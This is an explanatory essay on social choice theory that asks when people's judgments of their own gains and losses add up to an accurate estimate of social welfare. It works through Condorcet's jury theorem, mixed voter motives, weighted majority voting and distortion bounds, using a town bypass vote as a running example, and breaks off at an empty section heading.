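# When People's Judgments of Their Own Outcomes Add Up to an Accurate Estimate of Social Welfare

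## What is being estimated, and from what

Social welfare is a measure of how well off an outcome leaves everyone it affects, taken together. Nobody can observe it directly, so a council that wants to know whether a new road would benefit its town usually has to rely on people's own answers, such as votes, survey replies or ratings. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine such answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes its subject as the aggregation of individual inputs, such as votes, preferences, judgments or welfare, into collective outputs. Political scientists face the same problem in elections, and AI developers face it when they train a system on the choices of paid raters and ordinary users.

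One way to estimate social welfare is to have each person report only how the outcome affects them, and have someone else add up the reports. Respondents don't need to know anything about anyone else. Whether the total is a good estimate depends on conditions that are often hard to meet, though fairly easy to state.

A *self-regarding judgment* is a person's judgment of how an outcome affects, or would affect, that person. A *social judgment* is a person's judgment of how an outcome affects everyone, or of which outcome is best for all. People can be wrong about either. A person's *stakes* are how much better one option is than the other for that person's well-being (Berndt Rasmussen 2013, *Democracy and the Common Good*). *Social welfare* here means the sum or the average of everyone's well-being, which rank the options in the same order as long as the number of people stays fixed.

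Suppose a town of 100 voters must decide whether to build a bypass. Sixty residents live along the old main road and would each gain one unit of well-being from a quieter street. Forty live near the new route and would each lose one unit. If they all vote on how the road would affect them, the bypass wins by 60 to 40. Its effect on social welfare is 60 − 40 = +20 units, or +0.2 per head. The vote matches the sum because everybody has the same stakes, so each vote represents the same amount of well-being and the winning margin is proportional to the net gain. When stakes are unequal, a majority can vote for an option that lowers social welfare.

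A self-regarding judgment is narrower than a preference, which can also reflect concern for other people. Suppose one of the forty would lose a unit but votes yes because two sisters on the main road would gain. The sisters' gains are then counted twice, once through their own votes and again through their sibling's, and the sibling's loss isn't counted at all. Anyone who wants to add up the answers therefore has to ask people to consider only their own gains and losses.

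### Why a sum

Adding up well-being to measure social welfare needs a defence, and the economist John Harsanyi published the best-known one in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences among lotteries, meaning options with uncertain results, obey the standard axioms of rational choice. One can then assign a utility to every result so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. He also assumed that an observer who ranks lotteries on behalf of society obeys the same axioms, and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. It follows that the observer's utility W is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ. In rough outline, this is because the indifference assumption makes W depend only on the individual utilities, and W must also preserve averages. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each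 person the average of their two utilities and must give the observer the average of the two social values, which is only always possible if W is linear. Reaching an unweighted sum takes further assumptions. Positive weights require that the observer favours whatever everyone favours, and equal weights require a common scale for different people's utilities and an observer who treats people alike. Critics, including Amartya Sen, have also objected that a number derived from someone's choices among lotteries need not measure how well off that person is.

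A planner who gives priority to the worst off needs a different measure of welfare. If the forty losers are the poorest people in town, and the planner counts a unit of their well-being as worth two of anybody else's, the bypass scores 60 − 80 = −20, even though the residents' answers haven't changed. The planner could not get that figure from the votes alone, because it depends on how well off people were before the proposal. An accurate estimate of the sum can therefore be badly wrong as an estimate of some other measure that its user has in mind.

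### Random and shared error

The accuracy of a pooled estimate depends largely on whether people's mistakes go in different directions or the same one. *Random error* consists of mistakes that differ from person to person, as when one resident forgets about the school run and another overrates the noise. Such mistakes tend to cancel out. If each of the 100 residents is typically off by half a unit, independently of the others, the average of their answers is typically off by only a twentieth of a unit, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers.

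*Shared error* consists of mistakes that many people make in the same direction, and pooling does not remove it. If a misleading traffic forecast leads all 100 residents to rate the bypass half a unit too low, the average is −0.3 instead of +0.2. Asking 10,000 people who had read the same forecast would not help. An error shared by fewer people can change the result of a vote. If eleven of the sixty residents who would gain believe a false rumour that the works will flood their cellars, the bypass loses by 51 to 49.

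The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet also saw this danger. His jury theorem shows how reliable a large majority can be when its members do better than chance. A voter who guesses blindly between two answers is right half the time, so there must be a reason when someone does worse. *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989) quotes Condorcet's explanation, which was prejudice. People tend to pick up prejudices from one another, so the resulting errors are shared.

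### Counting interests or judging the common good

Philosophers have long disagreed about which of the two judgments a voter should supply. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, defined a community's interest as the sum of its members' interests. His ally James Mill built a theory of representation on that idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill*, the theory rests on two premises: each person is the best judge of his own interests, and the public interest is the sum of all individual interests except "sinister" ones, meaning interests in profiting at the public's expense. It follows that a government becomes more representative as more people are allowed to vote.

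Mill's *Government*, an essay for the Encyclopaedia Britannica, argues by elimination. Anyone who holds power over others will use it for private gain, whether a king or an aristocracy of a few hundred or many thousands. The community as a whole is the exception, because it "cannot have an interest opposite to its interest" and so can act against that interest only by mistake. Mill also considered whether a majority might oppress a minority. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, each of its members gets only half the benefit of oppressing one person. Mill expected the ordinary benefits of good government to outweigh this gain, but that is a guess about their relative sizes and may not hold everywhere. He was then willing to shrink the electorate a good deal. He thought children could go without a vote because their parents' interests included theirs, and nearly all women could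 because their fathers' or husbands' interests did. He also thought a voting age of forty would do little harm, since most older men have sons.

None of this requires selfless voters. Gunn (1968), in *Jeremy Bentham and the Public Interest*, argues that Bentham expected electors to keep their private ambitions, and that he worried instead about people voting for the interests of others out of greed or fear. The worry makes sense if votes are treated as measurements, because a bribed vote carries no information about how the outcome affects the voter.

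In the chapter "Voting" of *The Social Contract* (1762, Standard Ebooks edition), Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that members of an assembly are asked whether a law conforms to the general will, the will for the common good that they share as citizens, and not exactly whether they approve of it. In his view, those who end up in the minority were mistaken about the general will. This changes what a 60 to 40 vote for the bypass means. If the residents cast self-regarding votes, faultless voters would produce that same result, because the road does harm the forty who said no. If they cast social judgments, all 100 answered the same question, which has one correct answer, so the forty were wrong and faultless voters would have produced 100 to 0.

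Rousseau called the total of private interests the "will of all" and ranked it below the general will. It was "no more than a sum of particular wills", in the translation quoted in SparkNotes' *Book II, Chapter III*. Yet he added that the general will remains once the pluses and minuses that cancel are taken away. The philosopher David Estlund, in the exchange with Waldron, suggests how that might work. Each voter leans a little towards private interest, and in a large crowd the leanings offset one another, unless a few factions lean together. This is again the distinction between random and shared error. But Bentham wanted the vote to register private benefits, such as a quieter street outside a voter's window, which Rousseau treated as a source of bias.

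John Stuart Mill, James's son, sided with Rousseau against his father. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he wrote that a vote is a trust and has no more to do with the voter's personal wishes than a juryman's verdict does. He thought his father's principle about the community had "more sound than meaning", because the community as a whole can have no interest except its own, whereas the individuals who vote can. He also pointed out that an electorate of all men would still have a class interest distinct from women's, for instance over the penalties for wife-beating or a married woman's right to her own property, which undermines the claim that husbands could vote on their wives' behalf. But part of his argument supports collecting self-regarding judgments, which relies on people's ability to estimate their own interests. He observed that a selfish man prefers a small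 private benefit to his share in a good law, partly because his habits of mind make him best able to estimate interests peculiar to himself.

The younger Mill's position was more mixed than his comparison of the voter to a juryman suggests. Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice?*, reads him as giving the vote two purposes: to communicate a person's interests, so that legislators take them into account, and to advance a view of the common good. Only judging the common good requires competence, and Turner uses this to explain how Mill could insist on a vote for nearly everyone and still propose extra votes for the better educated.

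Jeremy Waldron's *Rights and Majorities* (1990) names the two kinds of vote after Bentham and Rousseau. A Benthamite vote reports the voter's own interest, so counting such votes roughly measures how much satisfaction each option offers. A Rousseauian vote states an opinion about the common good, and counting such votes gives evidence about a question whose answer does not depend on the count. Waldron also separates a person's reasons for voting from an official's reasons for acting on the result. Someone may vote for a lower speed limit because lives matter more than fast cars, and still accept that the old limit should stand if most people disagree. But if everybody voted for whatever they thought the majority believed, voting would collapse as a practice. Similarly, survey respondents who give the answer they expect from others add nothing to the estimate.

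Sen drew a parallel distinction in 1977 between aggregating people's interests and aggregating their judgments about what society should do, and argued that one formal framework could not handle both. The usual framework, which Kenneth Arrow introduced in 1951, uses only each person's ranking of the options. Sen found this inadequate for interests. A ranking shows that a resident would rather not have the bypass, but not how much the resident would lose or how badly off the resident already is. For judgments about what society should do, the relevant missing information is how reliable each voter's judgment is, not how much the voter has at stake.

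Real ballots seldom make clear which judgment voters are supposed to make. Kendall and Matsusaka (2026) give the example of a measure to raise property taxes to pay for flood levees. A voter can consider the community's protection or their own taxes and flood risk, but has only one yes-or-no vote to express both judgments. We also can't assume that people vote their own preferences. In *Unveiling the vote*, Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit argue that, on rational choice assumptions, no large election is likely to get people to do so reliably, with or without a secret ballot.

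When some people vote their own interest and others vote for the common good, the result can be worse than if everyone voted on the same basis. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) describes a case, originally from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, whose numbers fit the bypass. Suppose 80 of the 100 residents believe the road would be best for the town, and this belief is as common among the losers as among the gainers. The 40 losers vote their own interest, so they all vote against. The 60 gainers vote for the common good, so 48 vote in favour and 12 against. The bypass fails by 52 to 48, but it would have passed by 60 to 40 if everyone had voted their own interest, or by 80 to 20 if everyone had voted for the common good.

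For estimating a sum, the self-regarding question has a practical advantage: it asks each resident about one effect, where the social question asks each resident about a hundred. Condorcet thought that an unenlightened people could safely decide matters of security, liberty and property, because there a direct personal interest could inform everyone well enough. How far beyond such matters the advantage extends depends on the answers to some further questions, which a person who collects judgments of this kind, or has to decide how far to trust them, can take in this order:

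1. Are people's stakes similar enough for a plain vote on self-interest to pick the better option?
2. Who is affected, including people without a vote, and how much weight should each answer carry?
3. Would people give better information about those they know, or about everyone, than about themselves?
4. Do people judge their own outcomes correctly, and if they err, do they err together?
5. Do they credit a gain or loss to the right cause, or does the bypass take the blame for a factory that closed in the same year?
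6. Where the answers go into training an AI system, how does the training combine them, and which effects never reach the raters at all?

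## When a vote on self-interest picks the better option

The vote on the bypass gave the right answer because all 100 residents knew whether the road would help or harm them. Real voters make mistakes about this, and a false rumour that fooled eleven residents was enough to reverse the result. In a large electorate, mistakes can cancel out if both sides make them at a similar rate. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is the starting point for calculating how reliable the vote then is.

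### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct by a standard that does not depend on the votes. The usual example is a jury deciding whether the defendant committed the crime. The theorem assumes that each member has the same probability c of judging correctly, that c is greater than ½, and that everyone votes for the option they judge correct. It also assumes that the judgments are independent, so learning that one member was right does not change the probability that another was. Under these assumptions, the majority in a group with an odd number of members is more likely to be right than any single member. The probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1.

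If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three different ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, for a total of 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. In Berndt Rasmussen's table, this rises to 73% with nine such voters and 85% with 25. When voters are right only 51% of the time, it takes a thousand of them to reach 74% and ten thousand to reach 98%.

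As a group grows, the share of correct votes settles near c, the chance that a vote is correct, just as the share of heads settles near one half over many tosses of a fair coin. The typical gap between the share and c shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters. A wrong majority becomes very unlikely once that gap is much smaller than the amount by which c exceeds one half. If c is below one half, a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong option.

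As it stands, the theorem covers only judgments about what is better for society, because it requires everyone to answer the same question. A resident near the new route who correctly judges their own interest votes against the road, even though the road is better for the town as a whole.

### Voters with different interests

The political scientist Nicholas Miller extended the theorem to such cases in a 1986 paper in *Information, Electorates, and Democracy*. Each option is better for some voters and worse for others, and every voter has the same probability, between one half and one, of recognising their own interest. The vote succeeds if the option that serves the larger group wins. Berndt Rasmussen reports that the probability of success is higher than that option's expected share of the vote, and that it rises towards 1 as the number of voters grows. A large electorate will therefore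 almost surely serve the majority's interest, even if all voters consider only their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats results of this kind separately from ordinary jury theorems, because the voters aim at their personal interest while the theorem is about the quality of the collective decision.

Berndt Rasmussen reached an equivalent result independently, by an argument that makes it easier to see where the reliability comes from. Let there be n voters with equal stakes. The majority, for whom the better option is also personally better, numbers n/2 + a, and the minority numbers n/2 − a. Each voter is right about their own interest with probability ½ + b. A majority member votes for the better option when right, so with probability ½ + b. A minority member votes for it only by mistake, so with probability ½ − b. The expected number of votes for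 the better option is

(n/2 + a)(½ + b) + (n/2 − a)(½ − b) = n/2 + 2ab.

Dividing by n gives the average probability that a vote goes to the better option, **½ + 2ab/n**. Since a and b are both positive, this is above one half whenever the majority and minority know their own interests equally well.

Condorcet's original theorem still doesn't apply, because it requires every voter to be right more than half the time, and the minority voters are right less often than that. Berndt Rasmussen uses later generalisations that allow voters to differ. In a large electorate, their average probability of being right only has to stay above one half. In a small group, that may not be enough. If one of three voters is always right and the other two are each right 28% of the time, the average is 52%, but the majority is right only 48% of the time. One generalisation rules out such cases, whatever the spread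 of abilities, by requiring the average to exceed one half by at least 1/(2n), where n is the number of voters. The average must then be at least about 67% for three voters, but only 50.05% for a thousand.

Suppose now that 55% of voters gain from an option, the rest lose by the same amount, and everyone is right about their own interest 60% of the time. Then a is 0.05n and b is 0.1, so the expected share of the vote is 0.5 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 51%. With 1,001 voters the expected count is about 10 votes above half, and chance typically moves the count by 15 or 16 votes in either direction (the standard deviation is the square root of 1,001 × 0.6 × 0.4). The better option wins about 74% of the time. With 10,001 voters the expected lead over half is 100 votes and chance typically moves the count by 49, so the better option wins 98% of the time. The same calculation for a few other cases gives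 these figures:

| Voters who gain | Voters right about their own interest | Expected share for the better option | It wins with 1,001 voters | It wins with 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 50.2% | 55% | 66% |
| 55% | 60% | 51% | 74% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 90% | over 99% |
| 55% | 75% | 52.5% | 97% | over 99% |

The better option becomes nearly certain to win as the electorate grows only if the majority keeps its share. If 501 people gain and 500 lose, and each is right about their own interest 60% of the time, the better option wins barely more than half the time. With ten times as many voters and still a majority of one, it would do no better. This matters little when everyone has the same amount at stake, because options that split the group almost evenly are then almost equally good. In this example, choosing the wrong one leaves the group one unit of well-being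 worse off.

The winning margin is a less reliable guide to how much welfare an option adds than the winner is to which option is better, because mistakes shrink the margin. In the example with 55% of voters gaining, faultless votes would give a lead of 10 percentage points, but the expected lead is only 2. In general, the expected lead is the true lead multiplied by 2b, which is 0.2 here. If each person stands to gain or lose one unit, the option adds 0.10 units per head, but an estimate from the expected lead would be only 0.02. An analyst who knew from other evidence that people were right 60% of the time could divide by 0.2 and recover the true figure. But the correction is sensitive to the accuracy figure used. An analyst who wrongly put accuracy at 55% would divide by 0.1 and report twice the true gain.

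### When the minority knows its interests better

Miller's result assumes that both sides recognise their interests equally well. This is doubtful in the bypass case, because the forty residents near the new route can see on the map that the road would pass their gardens, while the sixty on the main road have to guess how much traffic would move away. Suppose that 80% of the forty and 55% of the sixty judge correctly. The expected share of the vote for the bypass is then 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 41%.

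Voters in both groups are right about their own interests more often than not, yet the better option, the bypass, usually loses. Adding voters in the same proportions makes it even less likely to win. One voter drawn at random would choose the bypass 41% of the time, a majority of 25 voters about 16% of the time, and a majority of 105 about 2%.

Goodin and Spiekermann (2014), in *Epistemic Solidarity as a Political Strategy*, worked out how accurate the majority has to be to win. For a large electorate, their condition amounts to multiplying each group's size by how far its accuracy exceeds one half, then comparing the products. The sixty score 60 × 0.05 = 3 and the forty score 40 × 0.30 = 12, so the forty can expect to win. To beat a minority that is right 80% of the time, the sixty would have to be right more than 70% of the time.

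The smaller the minority, the less accurate the majority needs to be. In Goodin and Spiekermann's main example, an elite is a fifth as numerous as the masses, and its members are right about their interests 70% of the time. The masses then need to be right only 54% of the time for the expected vote to be a tie. If they are right less often, the elite's option is expected to win. In a small society of 100 ordinary people and an elite of 21, the option that serves the 100 wins 56% of the time if they are right 55% of the time, but only 28% if they are right 51% of the time.

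Goodin and Spiekermann suggest a remedy in which members of the larger group first hold a ballot among themselves on which option serves their interests, and then all vote for the winner. Condorcet's original theorem applies to this ballot because everybody in the group is answering the same question, so a larger group is more likely to be right. If each of the 100 members is right 55% of the time, their ballot is right 84% of the time. Since they outnumber the elite, they then carry the main vote as well, which raises their chance of success from 56% to 84%. But if the elite uses this method while the masses vote separately, the masses' chance of success falls to 16%.

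The method requires people to know who shares their interests, which may be hard for people who are unsure what those interests are. It can still work when many people abstain. In a very large society with the same proportions, where the masses are right 51% of the time and the elite votes individually, the masses can expect to win if little more than 6% of them pool their views. People may also join the wrong group. In one set of simulations in which only the elite pooled its views, the elite did best when about 15% of people misjudged which group they belonged to. More of the masses than of the elite made this mistake because there were more of them, and those who joined the elite's ballot voted as the elite's majority decided.

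This is a reason for someone running a survey to let people who are affected in the same way confer before they answer. But when the internal ballot of the 100 picks the option that is worse for them, as it does 16% of the time, all of them vote against their own interests. Someone who adds up the final votes would see a unanimous group and couldn't tell that its members had been close to evenly divided.

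### Mixed motives

The bypass vote that failed by 52 to 48 comes from Jonathan Wolff's mixed-motivation problem, in which only some people vote on self-interest. In the general version, option A serves 40% of voters, who vote on their own interest, and option B serves the other 60%, who vote for what they think is best for everyone. A fifth of each group wrongly believes that A is best for everyone, so A wins with 52%.

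Berndt Rasmussen, who cites a similar analysis by Graham from 1996, replies that the worse option wins because of mistaken beliefs and that the mixture of motives is irrelevant. In part of the argument, voters make no mistakes. If they all vote on self-interest, B wins by 60 to 40. If they then switch, one at a time, to voting for the common good, those who gain from B keep voting for B, and those who gain from A change their vote to B. No switch reduces B's lead, so no mixture of the two motives can make B lose.

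In the other part, everyone votes on self-interest, but a fifth of those who would gain from B wrongly think that A would be better for them. A again wins with 52%. Berndt Rasmussen thinks this shows that Wolff's problem has nothing to do with mixed motives.

That goes too far, because the second example changes the voters' mistakes as well as their motives. In Wolff's case, voters are wrong only about the common good, not about their own interests. A fair test keeps those beliefs fixed and changes only the motives. As in the bypass version, B then receives 60% of the vote if everyone votes on self-interest, 80% if everyone votes for the common good, and 48% in Wolff's mixture. So Wolff's result requires both the false beliefs and the mixture of motives, and the better option wins if either is corrected.

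The result also depends on which voters have which motive. If those who gain from A vote for the common good while those who gain from B vote on self-interest, B receives all of the 60% and four-fifths of the 40%, or 92% in total. If public-spirited voters are equally common on both sides, B's expected share is between 60% and 80%. Wolff's mixture does harm because the minority votes on its own interests, which it knows perfectly, while the majority votes on the common good, which it gets wrong a fifth of the time. Goodin and Spiekermann's comparison gives the same result, with 40 × 0.5 = 20 for the side that gains from A and 60 × 0.3 = 18 for the side that gains from B. The majority loses narrowly, and would have won if its members had been right about the common good 84% of the time.

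Wolff and his critics disagree less than their dispute suggests. Futility Closet reports that Wolff thought the argument depended on the possibility that people who vote on moral grounds are wrong about what is right. Anyone who collects votes or survey answers and suspects mixed motives should therefore try to find out whether people who would gain are answering a different question from people who would lose. Mixed motives are much less of a worry when the mixture is the same in both groups.

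The claim that only mistaken beliefs do damage fails when people vote for the interest of a subgroup, such as a family, a street or a trade. Berndt Rasmussen accepts that the reply does not cover such voters. In an example from the thesis, one voter casts the deciding vote for the good of their family, although the other option is better both for that voter and for everyone taken together. The bypass vote can fail in the same way. Suppose that eleven of the sixty people on the main road understand that they would gain, but vote no out of loyalty to relatives near the new route. Although nobody believes anything false, the bypass loses by 51 to 49, as it did after the false rumour.

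When there are just two options, only people who stand to gain from the better one can do this kind of harm, because a loser who votes against self-interest is voting for the better option. Loyalties can also cancel out. If eleven of the forty vote yes for the sake of relatives on the main road, the result returns to 60 to 40. The damage depends on whether more votes switch one way than the other, so people who vote for their families' sake can still produce a good result if their loyalties run in both directions.

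Berndt Rasmussen's final test is whether the average probability that a vote goes to the better option, whatever the voter's motive, exceeds one half by the margin of 1/(2n). In Wolff's case the average is 48%, so the bad result is no surprise. The condition is simple to state but hard to apply, because a result of 52 to 48 could come from a slim majority that voted faultlessly or from a large majority in which many people were misinformed or loyal to somebody else.

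### Equal stakes, two options and independent errors

Even when everyone correctly votes for their own interests, the result may not be best for social welfare. Miller counts a vote as successful if the majority's interests prevail, but this matches the greater sum of well-being only if voters have similar amounts at stake. If each of the forty would lose three units from the bypass while each of the sixty would gain one, the road would lower social welfare by 60 units. A larger and better-informed electorate would then be more likely to choose it.

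If everyone votes correctly, the majority's option can be better even when stakes are unequal. The minority's average loss, as a multiple of the majority's average gain, has to be smaller than the number of majority voters per minority voter. That limit is 1.5 for a 60 to 40 split and about 1.2 for a 55 to 45 split. A close vote is therefore weak evidence about welfare unless there is good reason to think that both sides have about as much to gain or lose. The weighted majority rule avoids this condition by giving people votes in proportion to their stakes, but it requires someone to measure those stakes.

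Turnout can cause a similar problem. The theorems assume that everyone votes, but a self-interested person may well stay at home, since a single vote rarely decides the result in a large electorate. If 60% of the gainers and 95% of the losers turn out for the bypass vote, and all of them vote correctly, the road loses 38 to 36.

The results so far also depend on there being only two options. This restriction is easy to relax when voters all answer the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Christian List and Robert Goodin in which voters choose among several options and the one with the most votes wins. Each voter only has to be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one, which may mean being right much less than half the time. The restriction is harder to relax for self-interested votes, because they can split between the better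 options even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the town is offered a northern bypass, a southern bypass or no bypass. Of the sixty voters on the main road, 35 slightly prefer the northern route and 25 the southern, though each would gain about one unit from either. The other forty would lose a unit from either road. No bypass wins with 40 votes, although either road would add about 20 units to social welfare.

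Voting on the options in pairs would fix that case but not every case. Berndt Rasmussen imagines a French presidential election with three candidates and three groups of voters of almost equal size. One group ranks Hollande first, Sarkozy second and Le Pen third. Another ranks Sarkozy first, Le Pen second and Hollande third. The third ranks Le Pen first, Hollande second and Sarkozy third. Hollande beats Sarkozy, Sarkozy beats Le Pen, and Le Pen beats Hollande, each time by about two to one. Pairwise votes therefore produce no overall winner, even if every voter has ranked the candidates correctly by self-interest.

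Another assumption is that people vote as they judge, which is more likely to hold when they vote on their own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a juror might vote against their own judgment. On a jury of nine, a juror who believes the defendant is guilty knows that their vote matters only if the other eight split evenly. In that case, four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, which gives the juror a reason to doubt their own view and vote to acquit. Residents voting on their own interests have less reason to think this way, because one person's vote reveals little about how the road would affect another, unless they live on the same street.

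The requirement that voters' errors be independent is probably the hardest to meet. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but votes can still share a cause, such as a news report that everybody has read. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards it as unrealistic to expect a large majority to be almost certainly right. In a version of Condorcet's theorem that allows for shared causes, the majority in a very large group is right about as often as the circumstances favor a correct judgment. If the shared evidence is misleading in one decision out of ten and helpful in the rest, the majority's reliability approaches 90% as the group grows.

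Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, proves versions of the theorem that do not need full independence, and argues that people can debate an issue at length without spoiling the result if each then votes on their own best judgment. Correlated errors make a large electorate behave like a smaller one, which may still be large enough for its majority to be reliable. Hawthorne finds that factions and slavish adherence to opinion leaders are especially harmful. In Berndt Rasmussen's extreme case, three voters' own judgments are right 70% of the time on average, but they all follow a respected member who is right only 60% of the time. Their majority is then right 60% of the time, and adding more followers would not improve it.

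When people vote on their own interests, a shared error also does damage by making one side more accurate and the other less. Suppose that 60% of the town would gain from the bypass and that everyone is right about their own interest 60% of the time, so the expected yes vote is 52%. A misleading traffic forecast then lowers every resident's probability of voting yes by ten percentage points. Those who would gain are now right only 50% of the time, those who would lose are right 70% of the time, and the expected yes vote falls to 42%. Any shift of more than two points would have put it below half.

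## Counting everyone affected, in proportion to their stakes

If each of the forty residents near the new route loses three units of well-being instead of one, the bypass still wins the vote 60 to 40, although it lowers social welfare by 60 units. A yes-or-no ballot gives people no way to report how much they would gain or lose.

The weighted majority rule corrects this by giving people votes in proportion to their stakes. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey made the case for it in 2010. With two options and self-interested voters who make no mistakes, it always selects the option with the greater total well-being. Berndt Rasmussen reconstructs the proof, which takes four steps:

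1. Call the options x and y. For each person, take their well-being under x minus their well-being under y. The result is positive for people who gain from x and negative for people who gain from y, and its size is the person's stake.
2. Each person casts votes equal to their stake for the option that is better for them. Option x therefore gets the sum of the positive differences, and y gets the sum of the negative ones with their minus signs removed.
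3. Subtracting y's votes from x's votes gives the sum of everyone's differences.
4. That sum is total well-being under x minus total well-being under y. So x gets more votes exactly when it produces more well-being.

In the new version of the bypass vote, the sixty supporters cast 60 votes and the forty opponents cast 120. The road is rejected by 60 votes, which equals the total well-being the town would have lost by building it. People with nothing at stake get no votes, and leaving them out doesn't make the result less accurate. If the two sides tie, the options are equally good, so the town can toss a coin.

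The rule also works for other measures of social welfare if the weights change to match. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version gives priority to the worse off by applying a function that rises more and more slowly to each person's level of well-being before taking the difference. With square roots, for example, a resident who goes from 25 units to 26 has a stake of about 0.10, while one who goes from 4 to 3 has a stake of about 0.27. If the sixty who gain start at 25 and the forty who lose start at 4, the bypass loses by 10.7 votes to 5.9, even though everyone gains or loses one unit.

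### How much welfare a vote can lose

*Distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable social welfare to the welfare of the option a rule selects. A rule with a distortion of 1 always picks the best option, while one with a distortion of 2 may pick an option half as good, but never worse. The computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006, and researchers now also apply it to AI training.

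If voters only rank the options, distortion has no upper limit. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, give the simplest case, in which one voter prefers a to b and another prefers b to a. Whichever option wins, the disappointed voter might have valued the other option a million times as much as the satisfied voter values the winner. Their main example is a proposal in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to allow taller buildings, which would increase affordable housing. Suppose 10% of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, who would each gain 100 units of welfare if it passed. The other 90% are homeowners who would each gain one unit if it failed. A referendum would reject the proposal by 90 to 10. Per hundred residents, accepting it is worth 1,000 units and rejecting it is worth 90, so the vote loses more than nine-tenths of the achievable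 welfare. If the renters had more at stake, the votes would be the same but the loss would be greater.

Guarantees become possible under assumptions that limit how much people's stakes can differ. One common assumption is that each person's utilities for all the options add up to the same total. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives bounds for this case: the best possible distortion grows roughly with the square of the number of options, or with the square root of that number if the rule may use chance. If people's losses are instead assumed to behave like distances, the best rule that doesn't use chance has a distortion of 3.

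Suppose a town must choose between two clinic sites two kilometres apart. Fifty-one residents live halfway between them, a few steps nearer to the first, and 49 live next to the second. If everyone votes for the nearer site, the first wins by 51 to 49. For each resident to visit once, they must then travel 149 kilometres in total, nearly three times the 51 kilometres they would travel to the second site. The ratio can't go above three, because nobody can lose more than the distance between the sites.

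Flanigan and colleagues let stakes differ without limit and ask what an organiser can achieve by knowing them. Under their condition of *stakes-proportionality*, each ballot counts in proportion to a single number measuring how much that voter stands to gain or lose. If this number is the gap in value between the voter's best and worst options, and everyone votes for their favourite, distortion falls from infinity to at most m, the number of options. The proof sets the value of each person's worst option at zero. The winner has at least 1/m of the weighted votes and gives everyone who voted for it their full stake, so it is worth at least 1/m of all the stakes combined. No option can be worth more than that total, so the best option is worth at most m times as much as the winner.

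No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below m − 1, because one number per voter doesn't show how good the middle-ranked options are. Suppose four equally large districts each want a new library in their own district, and all rank the town centre second. If the centre is nearly as good for everyone as their own district, its total value is about four times that of any other site. If it is too far away for anyone to use, it is worth nothing. The rankings and stakes are the same in both cases, so a deterministic rule that uses only these must pick the same site in both, and will be wrong in one. With only two options, there are no middle-ranked options, so the weighted vote always picks the better one.

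Rough knowledge of stakes is often enough. Flanigan and colleagues prove that if estimates of people's stakes are wrong by at most some factor relative to one another, distortion grows by at most that factor. In the housing example, the renters have 100 times as much at stake as the homeowners, but any weight above 9 produces the right result. In the bypass vote, the forty need a weight of just over 1.5. A council that knows only that one side has several times as much at stake can do much better than if it counted everyone equally.

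### Asking people how much they have at stake

If officials ask people how large their stakes are, people who know that a larger stake brings more votes have a reason to exaggerate. If residents can claim up to ten units, the sixty and the forty all do best to claim ten each. The bypass is then approved by 600 to 400, the same proportions as in a plain vote. Officials could instead estimate the stakes from evidence such as traffic noise or rents, but Flanigan and colleagues warn that there may be no publicly acceptable case for giving a particular group more votes.

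Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, considers a partial remedy in which each person's answers are rescaled so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. Nobody can then gain by inflating all their numbers, although strategic voters will still give every option either a 0 or a 1. But rescaling also removes real differences in stakes. With two options, everyone's rescaled stake is 1, so the result is a plain majority vote again.

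More of the information is kept if people spread a fixed number of votes over several decisions. Berndt Rasmussen imagines a pub whose customers vote on whether to show golf or football, whether to charge for entry and whether to allow smoking. Each third of the customers cares intensely about a different question and is outvoted on it by the other two thirds, who barely care. Suppose that people gain three units from getting their way on their main question and one unit from getting their way on each of the others. Plain voting gives everyone two units, from the questions that matter less to them. If people spread five votes in proportion to their stakes, each group wins its main question by three votes to two, and everyone gets three units. Exaggerating now has a drawback, because an extra vote on one question leaves one fewer for the rest.

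Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tried two such schemes on 647 Californians, using four propositions prepared for the 2016 state ballot. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions by importance. Half then received one bonus vote to add to any proposition, a form of *storable votes*. The other half used a simplified form of *quadratic voting*, in which people can concentrate their votes but lose some total voting power if they do. For instance, they could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each or one vote with a weight of 2.

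Neither scheme changed the result on any proposition. Casella and Sanchez therefore drew 10,000 electorates at random from each half of the participants and simulated the votes under several assumptions about behaviour. They used the points to measure welfare and calculated how much of the possible gain over random decisions each method achieved. Storable votes achieved 85% on average, against 71% for majority voting in the same half. Quadratic voting achieved 98%, against 94%. These differences were not statistically significant. Minorities won at least one proposition in about a third of the simulations, and some of these victories lowered welfare.

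The points are also an imperfect measure of self-regarding stakes. Participants reported how important each issue was to them, and someone may find immigration policy very important without being personally affected by it. A fixed budget treats everyone as if they had the same total at stake. A renter who could lose a home, a bus route and a clinic in the same year gets the same budget as someone who would barely be affected by any of the three decisions.

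### When equal votes are enough

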